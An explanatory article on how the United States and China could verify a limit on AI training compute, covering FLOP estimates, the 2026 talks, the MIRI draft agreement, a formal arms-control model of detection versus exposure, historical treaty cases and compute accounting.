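# How much two rival states must disclose and inspect to trust a limit on AI training

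## What a training limit is and why rivals would need to check it

A training limit is an agreed ceiling on the computation that a developer may use to train one AI model. Researchers have proposed such limits as a way for states to slow or halt work on the most capable systems. The proposals usually concern the United States and China, where most of that work happens. As of December 2026, no two states have agreed to one.

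If two rival states agreed to limit AI training, each would want to know whether the other was keeping to the limit. Checking this is called verification. An inspector who can confirm that a rival kept the limit will usually learn other things too, such as how the rival builds its models or how many chips its factories make. Nobody has run a verification regime for AI, so what follows relies on formal models, the history of arms control, engineering proposals and a few early prototypes.

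### Training runs and how to measure them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the system responds to an input. Training adjusts these numbers from more or less random starting values. A program feeds the model a batch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the program measures the error. The program then calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. This cycle repeats over trillions of fragments of text, called tokens. A training run is the whole process from the first batch to the last, and developers usually add further rounds of training on particular tasks.

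All of this is arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP in a run measures its size. A common rule of thumb gives that total as

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) that trains on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. In designs that switch on only part of the model for each token, the formula includes only the active parameters.

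Numbers of this size are easier to understand when converted into chips and time. An AI chip is a specialised data-centre processor that developers use to train large models. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's widely used H100, performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day if it achieves 40 per cent of its peak in practice. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take one such chip about 80 years, or a thousand of them about a month. A run a hundred times larger, at 10^26 FLOP, would take 30,000 chips a little over three months. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, those 30,000 chips need some 42 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes.

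The main reason to think a training limit could be checked is that frontier development (work on the most capable models of the day) needs a large amount of physical hardware. Code fits on a small drive, but 30,000 chips need a large building, a heavy power connection and a cooling plant, and somebody has to manufacture and ship them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for verification on AI chips being expensive and specialised, and on frontier development taking thousands of them. The supply chain that makes the chips is also concentrated, which helps in tracking new ones.

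But some of the chips a state uses are in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The US tightened its rules on both routes in November 2026, so the shares may turn out lower. Even so, counting only the chips inside China would miss a good deal of the computing power it uses.

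### The same chips do two jobs

Running a trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Inference uses only the prediction step, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and doesn't change the parameters.

Developers use largely the same chips to train AI models and to run them. A data centre that answers customers' questions this week can train a new model next week, and it will look the same from the road or from orbit and use much the same power. An inspector who counts a state's chips can therefore work out the most it could have trained in a given period, but not what it did train. A ban on large data centres would be a crude solution, and it would also take away the use of existing AI, which most advocates of a limit want to keep. For Scher and colleagues, chip monitoring therefore starts with finding out whether chips are training new models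 or running old ones.

Inspectors can look for differences in how chips exchange data. Thousands of chips training one model together must keep exchanging large amounts of data to stay synchronized, whereas chips that serve customers can work in small, mostly separate groups. Newer training methods make this difference less reliable. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a scoring program rates them, and the training process makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, so a good part of such a run can look like ordinary service to customers, and an operator could describe it that way to hide the training.

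So the inspector has to find out what the chips computed, which leads towards examining the code, data and model, the things the other side least wants to show.

### Two roles and two ways to fail

Each check involves an inspecting state and an inspected state. Under a mutual agreement, each country takes both roles, and a rule it finds attractive as the inspector may look much worse when it is inspected.

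Checking normally begins with the inspected state declaring its chips, sites and training runs. This declaration proves nothing by itself, but it gives the inspecting state specific claims to test. If inspectors find a false entry, they also have evidence of bad faith, which they would not have if the state had stayed silent.

The arrangement could fail if a state cheats and nobody notices. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so the United States could lose its lead in that time if it kept to a limit that China secretly ignored. China has to worry that if it complied and the United States secretly did not, it might fall further behind. Even unfounded suspicion can do damage, because a government that cannot rule out cheating by its rival has a reason to hedge with a secret project of its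 own, even if it would have preferred to comply.

The other failure is espionage through inspection. A truthful list of China's chips would show Washington how well American export controls were working, and perhaps which smuggling routes to close next. American developers would worry about the theft of models and training methods. Scher and colleagues count the risk of leaking sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their plan. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which deals with the current talks between the two governments, lists access, verification and relative advantage among the concerns that could trouble any bilateral discussion of AI safety. Wider access makes cheating harder to hide and spying easier, so a workable agreement needs a level of access at which both states would still rather stay in than leave.

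### Where the talks stand

The two governments talk about AI, but so far about other matters. In November 2024 they reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a policy paper on the website of Sandia National Laboratories, proposed building on that agreement with official talks about military AI. The current dialogue dates from the Beijing summit of May 2026. Asia Society observed that China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement.

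In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The two countries held the first round of their AI dialogue that month during trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A few days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit, they agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for incidents, according to the Chinese announcement (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The American fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Stan also quoted Michael Kratsios, who directs the White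 House science office, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Before the leaders met again, Bessent said that the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods of testing models and to set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control. On 20 November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This was the most concrete restraint of the autumn, but no written statement released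 after the talks included it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. Neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The Taiwanese news site udn, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave November 27 as the date of the dialogue round due that month. It is unclear whether officials met that day and, if they did, what they produced.

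None of these accounts mentions a limit on training or data-centre inspections, though officials may have raised either in private. Public suggestions for the agenda can also be modest. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

Trump has spoken against new restraints on AI. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything that would "control and stifle" it. But he also said AI had "some bad elements" that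 needed careful management.

Pressure to pace AI development comes partly from the industry itself. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that efforts to control AI need time above all, and that the US and Chinese governments could help create it. Representative Yassamin Ansari went further and called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reported. The developers' request is probably the easiest of these for a reluctant administration to accept, because it is for tools rather than a limit. A government can fund verification research while refusing any limit, and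 it will need the results if it later changes its mind, since amodo argues that verification would let both countries slow down without naive trust in each other.

### Two proposals that depend on checking

The most detailed plan for a training limit comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American research organisation that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, as a likely cause of human extinction. The plan is a draft agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, and each would keep independent means of verifying compliance. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new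 ones as they leave the factory, and monitor what the chips do.

These thresholds are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the agreement would have forbidden both. They defend the low thresholds by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable each year. For that reason the draft restricts some AI research as well as training, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other means, to detect forbidden work. These methods are more intrusive than counting hardware, and would bring inspectors closer to ideas that a rival might want to steal.

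A low ceiling is also harder to enforce, because runs near it need far fewer chips than a frontier run and are therefore less conspicuous. A thousand chips can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month, and a hundred chips can reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in about three days. A ceiling of 10^26 would be much easier to police, because a violator would have to hide tens of thousands of chips or run a smaller number for years, but it would allow the models that MIRI wants to prevent. Scher and colleagues believe that their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. They acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken it, that it would give up the American lead, and that the political will for it does not exist.

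*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from a more diplomatic position. The Safe AI Forum published the paper, by twelve Chinese and Western authors, on 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. It examines how the two countries could turn shared safety goals into concrete claims that one side can check, but does not argue for a particular ceiling. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. The ordinary meaning of these words suggests that oversight involves people with access to sites and records, proof involves technical evidence that a claim is true, and infrastructure involves checks that work through the chips and data centres themselves. A training limit would probably draw on all three, because inspectors who count chips learn little about how they are used, and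 a proof about one declared run cannot rule out training at a hidden site.

Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that arrangements both countries could accept will need more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry. They also discuss how both countries could come to trust the research itself. This matters in practice because neither government is likely to rely on a measuring device that the other designed and built alone.

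## How much detection is needed and how much exposure is tolerable

The tension between catching cheats and giving away secrets troubled arms control long before AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use a formal model of this tension to explain why states so seldom agree to limit weapons when both would save money by doing so. They argue that states refuse inspections because a rival would see too much. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, incomplete because inspections could remove that fear.

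The model concerns weapons in general, but it applies fairly directly to a limit on AI training. It also separates two questions that negotiators tend to conflate: how likely detection has to be, and how much exposure a state can tolerate.

### Who moves, and what each side learns

Two states bargain over disputed issues for an indefinite number of rounds. One might arm in secret, and the other watches for this. Under a training limit, arming means training a model above the ceiling, so the state that might arm is the inspected state and the other is the inspecting state.

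The inspecting state moves first. It can offer terms on the disputed issues, or it can give up on bargaining and act against its rival at some loss to itself, through war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. With AI, this action would most likely be a race to train larger models. If the inspecting state makes an offer, the inspected state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and then accepts or rejects the terms. Rejection leads to conflict. If it accepts, it then decides in secret whether to invest in arms. The investment uses up resources and succeeds only some of the time. Success becomes public at once, since a state that has gained power wants its rival to know. If the investment fails, the state can invest again in the next round.

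At the start of that next round, the inspecting state receives a signal about whether its rival invested. If the rival is closed, the signal comes only from the inspecting state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence (its "national technical means"). If the rival is open, inspectors and records improve the signal. In both cases the signal can miss cheating, but in this model it never gives a false alarm.

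Without a deal, the inspected state stays closed and arms, and its rival either tolerates this or responds. Coe and Vaynman note in the article's online appendix that the state stays closed to protect other information whose exposure would hurt it in a conflict. Its secrecy doesn't hide the arming, because everyone expects it.

Under a deal, the inspected state instead refrains from arming, and perhaps admits inspectors, in return for better terms on the disputed issues. If the inspecting state catches it cheating, the better terms end and the two states go back to arming or conflict.

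### The required detection level

The inspected state will comply if cheating costs it at least as much as it gains, on average. Coe and Vaynman express this as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_n − V_p]

where

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one (between 0 and 1);
- λ is the chance that one round of cheating succeeds;
- τ is the chance that the inspecting state detects a round of cheating that has not yet succeeded;
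- S is the surplus, the value that the deal saves the two states together compared with its collapse;
- k is the cost of one round of cheating;
- W_n is what the inspected state can expect once it has succeeded in arming;
- V_p is what it can expect after its rival catches and punishes it.

The right-hand side is the incentive to cheat. A state that cheats spends k, then has probability λ of gaining W_n − V_p one round later. The left-hand side is what it risks losing. The inspecting state can offer a reward of at most S for compliance, because it would be better off without the deal if it offered more. The cheating state loses that reward if its arming succeeds, since success is public, or if the arming fails and the inspecting state notices. If the arming fails undetected, the cheating state loses only k.

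Solving for τ gives the required detection level, the lowest detection probability at which cheating does not pay:

τ = {[−k + δλ(W_n − V_p)] / (δS) − λ} / (1 − λ)

To illustrate the condition with invented values, let δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1 and S = 2. The disputed issues are worth 1 per round, or 1/(1 − δ) = 20 over all future rounds, and the deal saves a tenth of everything at stake. With a prize of 4, the right-hand side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.28. The left-hand side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so τ must be at least 0.09/1.71, or about 5 per cent.

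| Prize for successful cheating | Required detection level per round | Chance that a state which keeps cheating succeeds before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 68% |
| 8 | 27% | 29% |
| 12 | 50% | 18% |

The last column follows from the same numbers, and its top row shows that a limit does not need inspectors who catch nearly everyone. A state that cheated round after round would get away with it about two times in three, but on average it would still gain nothing, because the prize is modest and it would forfeit the benefits of the deal whether or not it was caught.

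With a prize of 8, doubling the surplus to 4 cuts the required level from 27 per cent to 8 per cent. Doubling λ, so that cheating succeeds twice as fast, raises it to 68 per cent. Speed is the worrying quantity for AI because Coe and Vaynman assume that rounds are short enough for the inspecting state to get fresh information many times before cheating is likely to succeed. If the inspecting state received records only once a quarter, a violator could start and finish a month-long run between two reports, and the assumption would fail.

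With short rounds, the required chance of detection is always below 1. In the example, certain detection would fail to deter only if the prize exceeded about 21, which is more than the 20 at stake. This holds generally because the inspected state is strictly better off under the deal, so it will not give up the deal for a small chance of success. Coe and Vaynman go further, concluding that two states could always find a deal, however large the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. Under perfect monitoring, cheating just starts the race that would have happened without a deal, and the other side sees it start.

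### Tolerable exposure

Real inspections reveal other things, and this puts a ceiling on openness. The ceiling comes from a further condition:

1 + δW_o − k + δ[λW_n + (1 − λ)V_c] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W_o is what the *inspecting* state could get from conflict while its rival is open, and it rises as the rival opens further. V_c is what the inspected state can expect if it shuts out the inspectors, tries to arm and fails the first time. The left-hand side is the sum of what the two states could get by leaving the agreement, one by exploiting what it has learned and the other by expelling the inspectors and arming. (The 1 is the value of the current round, which the two have already divided.) The right-hand side is the total they have to share. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of that total will keep both states in the agreement.

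Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the inspecting state can expect 12 without a deal and the inspected state 6, which leaves the surplus of 2. Successful cheating would bring the inspected state 14, a prize of 8. Under the condition, W_o then cannot exceed about 13.3, so the tolerable exposure is whatever improves the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict by no more than about 1.3.

The inspecting state would promise not to use what it learns, but nobody can enforce that promise. Suppose American inspectors discovered that China had far fewer working chips than Washington had believed. A race that had looked risky would now look winnable, whatever Washington had promised. China can foresee this, so it refuses access. Washington then cannot be sure that China is complying, and the deal can fail even though both governments wanted it and neither meant to cheat.

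Exposure also changes how much detection is needed. Once exposure makes conflict more attractive to the inspecting state than carrying on without a deal, that state will punish cheating with conflict, which changes the punishment values in the formula. The inspected state faces a worse punishment, which helps to deter it. But the inspecting state now has a better alternative to the deal, so it has less to offer as a reward. If one side gains from exposure exactly what the other loses, the smaller reward outweighs the harsher punishment, and more detection is needed. In the example, the required detection level rises from 27 per cent to about 35 per cent by the time exposure reaches its cap.

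Whether a deal is possible depends on how much exposure each increase in detection brings. Suppose national technical means alone give a detection probability of 10 per cent. If each further ten points of detection shift 0.3 units of value to the inspecting state, any level between about 31 and 53 per cent will support a deal. If each ten points shift a whole unit, the upper limit falls to 23 per cent. No deal is then possible, because the minimum required is 27 per cent even before accounting for exposure, which raises it further.

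In this version of the model, one state arms and the other monitors, but a training limit between the United States and China would bind both. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can each arm and monitor, and the results are similar. The surplus now has to cover both states' temptations, and too severe a trade-off on either side prevents an agreement.

### Warships, palaces and missiles

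The easiest agreements avoid the trade-off between detection and exposure because each side can see enough from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about a new one before long. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought this hardly mattered.

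The same powers could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Civil aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and conscription could expand an army quickly, so outside observation was not enough. Inspection would probably have worked, as Allied supervision of Germany had after 1918, but Britain refused it. According to Coe and Vaynman, British ministers feared that inspectors would discover how little war material the country had in stock, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". They were worried about revealing this to France, a friendly state that relied on a British guarantee against Germany. A government with fewer or less reliable AI chips than others supposed would have much the same reason to keep inspectors out.

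Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the worst case. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension from outside, and Iraq had hidden such programmes before. Thorough inspection meant entering Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioning the security office that had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office protected him, while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors at these sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

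Two pairs of Cold War negotiations come closer to a controlled comparison. In the first, the United States proposed in 1964 to freeze the numbers of missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials privately disliked having inspectors at their own plants about as much as the Soviets did. Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers without inspections. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman credit reconnaissance satellites for the change. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines. A freeze in 1964 would also have locked in a Soviet disadvantage, which gave Moscow another reason to refuse. Vaynman's later work with Tristan Volpe gives more weight to the fact that military missiles had moved into silos while space rockets still stood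 on open pads, so analysts could tell them apart.

The other pair led to the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive factories.

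In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed continuous access to a single production site. The Soviet factory that made the banned SS-20 missile also made the SS-25, which remained legal. The two missiles had identical first stages but different second stages. A sensor at the factory gate could check the dimensions of the second stage through the closed canister without showing the Americans how the SS-25 worked. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals wanted secrecy largely to hide disorder. The inspectors could still have missed some violations, but both governments now thought they would see enough while revealing little.

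Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these settings make up about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure includes all spending in those arms races, not just the spending that the trade-off caused. They also chose the cases and judged the severity of the trade-off partly from what officials said about it, so knowing the outcome may have influenced their judgement. For sceptics, the weakest point in the INF comparison is that Mikhail Gorbachev took power between the rounds of talks. Still, the same two states had earlier failed to agree on the same missiles, and one of the changes between the rounds was a less revealing way of checking them.

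### Where AI data centres fall

Vaynman and Volpe sort technologies by two variables that would affect how severe the trade-off between detection and exposure is for AI. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors are likely to see.

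Missiles in silos are easy to distinguish from civilian technology and have few uses, so they are relatively easy to limit. Civilian and military nuclear programmes are harder to tell apart because they share much of their equipment. But inspecting a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft, so states have accepted intrusive inspections. Warships are easy to recognise, but inspecting them up close could expose many other secrets, which favours observing them from outside. Technologies that are widely used and hard to distinguish from their civilian versions fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone. They place cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology there, and they expect military AI to join them.

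Part of this forecast does not apply to a training limit. The limit would cover every run above the ceiling, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to study source code to work out whether a model was military or civilian. They would still have to tell one large run from many small jobs, which is hard when the same chips do both.

The problem of integration cannot be avoided in the same way. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, places AI computing uneasily between missile silos and biotechnology. He points out that a single cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checked its size and use could learn how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

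States could reduce the problem by keeping military work in separate buildings that are exempt from inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, as Coe and Vaynman describe it, no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They defend the omission, arguing that Iran might have refused a more complete regime and that a partial one can be enough. How well this would work for AI depends on the compute limit, since an exempt military site could hide the chips for a 10^24 FLOP run much more easily than those for a 10^26 FLOP run.

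### Where the model fits AI poorly

Real monitoring would sometimes flag a violation when a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of these false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain.

A bigger difficulty is that both states in the model know all the pay-offs. In reality, nobody knows what an AI system trained with ten times the permitted computation would be worth to the state that owned it. Governments may also disagree about who would win a race, and inspecting chips will not settle that disagreement. Suppose that 20 is at stake, as before, and each government values racing at 11 because it expects to come out ahead. They cannot both be right, since their expectations add up to 22, but no split of the 20 would give both governments as much as they expect from racing.

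A lead in AI might be decisive. If it were worth 18 of the 20 at stake, the required detection level would rise to about 83 per cent. Very good monitoring could in principle still support a deal, but only if the complying state were as ready to race as it would have been without the agreement. A state that had dismantled its large clusters would respond later. Timing would also be critical, because the violator could copy a finished model and keep it. Daley adds that a leading state that believed a lead would be decisive would have little reason to join even a weaker agreement, under which states only warned each other of large runs, though a state that was behind might welcome one.

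### Three inspections or seven

None of this settles what probability of detection a government should insist on. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

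Each number was a judgment about how much doubt a government should live with, and Daley stresses that neither came from a seismologist. The model helps show what the two sides could have been disagreeing about. Suppose that twenty earthquakes a year look suspicious, that one of them is a test, and that inspectors choose their visits at random. Three visits have a 15 per cent chance of reaching the test, and seven have a 35 per cent chance. If each round lasts a year and the earlier invented values apply, three visits are enough to deter cheating for a prize of 4. For a prize of 8, the required level is 27 per cent, so three visits are too few and seven are enough. Two governments could agree on every seismic reading and still want different numbers of visits, because they disagree about how much a secret test would be worth.

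How much a violation matters also depends on its size and on who commits it. The New Atlantis' *Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?* (2010) suggests that 1,566 deployed Russian warheads, one per cent over the limit, would perhaps not gravely endanger the United States. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, on a proposed ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, observes that secret material for 30 more weapons would not entirely upset the balance if China already had between 200 and 300. For a state with none, even one or two would matter. When two states set a required detection level for a training limit, they likewise need to specify the size of the violation to be detected, which could be a run slightly over the ceiling or one a hundred times larger.

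Governments also brought different principles to the talks. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Washington regarded promises to disarm without adequate control as empty gestures, while Moscow regarded verifying military activities without disarmament as close to espionage. In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher follows the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that the assumptions behind American policy also shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement.

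One example is the dispute over muffled explosions. A state can weaken the seismic signal of a test by detonating it in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on geology, construction and what other traces it would leave. Daley recounts that opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheating state, while supporters stressed how hard the technique would be to carry out. Technical evidence narrowed the range of reasonable positions but did not settle the dispute.

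Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics explains less than it seems to. In their account, hawks and doves disagreed about how likely and how serious cheating would be. If inspections had revealed only whether a country was cheating, the two countries could have adopted whatever level of monitoring their most sceptical factions wanted. This argument holds for sceptics who have a level in mind, but not for opponents who want no treaty and will raise the standard each time a proposal meets it.

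### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that with AI these difficulties reinforce one another. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but set no ceiling on training. Each state worries about what its rival could infer from compliance data. Chip records might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments or the reliability of a country's computing infrastructure, especially when combined with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring. So the inspected state restricts the data, which leaves its rival less certain of compliance.

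Better AI analysis can extract more evidence of cheating from the restricted data, but also more secrets. The inspected state must also consider what future systems might find in data its rival has stored, so it assumes the worst about any request for access. Domestic opponents in the rival state point to the remaining uncertainty and demand a higher standard, which requires more access, and the cycle repeats. For this reason, Daley thinks a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

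In the model's terms, better analysis raises both τ and W_o for the same amount of access. The room for a deal shrinks if exposure grows faster than detection and expands if detection grows faster. Daley's argument is conceptual and does not establish which will happen, though he is right that more detection alone does not determine whether a deal becomes easier.

The best reply is Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), which separates new monitoring technologies by what they do. Technologies that let a state see more without its rival's consent make agreement easier, because the rival is exposed whether or not it signs. If AI helps Washington read satellite images of Chinese data centres, China loses those secrets even if it refuses a deal, so only the *extra* exposure from inspections and reports counts against signing. Technologies that give the inspected state demonstrable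 control, meaning that it can limit what a device collects and confirm that the limit holds, also ease the trade-off between detection and exposure. Technologies that help a state hide things make the trade-off worse. AI could do that as well, which is one reason the article's conclusion is quite pessimistic.

Daley says compliance data must be technically separable from secrets, which is close to asking for demonstrable control. He expects such measures to slow the cycle, not stop it. The INF talks suggest that the cycle can also run in reverse. American officials first asked for access to everything, then saw the problems this would cause them at home, and ended up with a device at one factory gate that measured very little.

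For AI, the reply helps more with finding data centres than with checking what they compute. Better satellites and analysis should make large, undeclared data centres harder to hide. They are much less useful for determining what the chips inside a known building are computing, which still requires the cooperation of the state that owns it. Limits on what each inspection device may collect would need constant attention. Even after the INF Treaty took effect, Soviet officials accused the Americans of collecting images at the factory gate that were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

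## What to declare, and in what form

Before inspectors can check a limit on training, negotiators must state it as a claim that evidence could disprove. The wording of that claim largely determines how much the inspected state must reveal.

### Three possible claims

If the limit is X FLOP, a state could claim that no training run under its control exceeds X, or that it has declared every run that does. It could instead make the much narrower claim that a particular set of chips does only permitted work, such as running existing models.

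The claim that no run exceeds X covers every chip the state has, because any of them could contribute to a forbidden run. The state doesn't have to describe most of its work in detail, but it must show that too little computing time is left over for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could do this through "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what the chips did, and inspectors confirm that it is right. The operator then shows that the unconfirmed chip-hours could not add up to a forbidden run.

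How much the operator has to explain depends on the training limit. A site with 10,000 H100-class chips, working at 40 per cent of their peak, can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, a violation could take only about a thirtieth of that, so inspectors need to account for about 97 per cent of the site's work. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, the site would need more than nine months to reach it, so one quarter's work needs little explanation unless the operator could combine it with work elsewhere. The low limit that MIRI prefers would therefore require a state to reveal more about every large site.

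The claim that every run above X is declared needs the same evidence of completeness, because the inspecting state still has to rule out a large undeclared run. The declaring state must also describe each large run. Daley's agreement without a ceiling would work this way, and so would the middle band in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. Before any run in that band, which starts at 10^22 FLOP, developers would have to hand over all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The draft requires this much partly because it also restricts training techniques, so inspectors have to check the code against an approved list, which a limit on size alone would not require.

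The claim about particular chips exposes only one site, so it is a sensible pilot, but it can't support a national limit until somebody has accounted for the country's other chips. The claim that no run exceeds X looks like the best basis for a training limit. It requires each state to disclose a complete list of its chips but very little about what any model is or does.

### What counts towards X

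The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. This covers pre-training (the first, general training on very large datasets), later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and large searches for good settings if they update parameters. The draft counts operations either in the number format the developer used or as their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever total is higher. This prevents a developer from shrinking the total by choosing a convenient format.

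There are two ways to arrive at the total. The formula in the first section multiplies parameters by tokens, and developers often keep both numbers secret. The other way is to count hardware:

total FLOP = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed and U the share of that peak they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of AI models, shows a developer doing this under the European Union's guidelines. Counting hardware gives away less about a model's design, and inspectors can compare it with the list of chips. The weak point is U. Thomson's developers measured it on their smaller model's runs and used those values to estimate the larger model's total. A state that wanted to hide FLOP could simply report a low U, so an agreement might fix U at the highest plausible value and accept that honest developers will look slightly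 over-sized.

Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference, so an agreement has to say which of the chips involved count. Thomson's developers set aside 32 chips in each reinforcement-learning stage to run a model that scored the attempts, and counted those chips in the total. Leaving such chips out would matter under a low limit, because at H100 speeds 32 chips perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a month, three times the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval.

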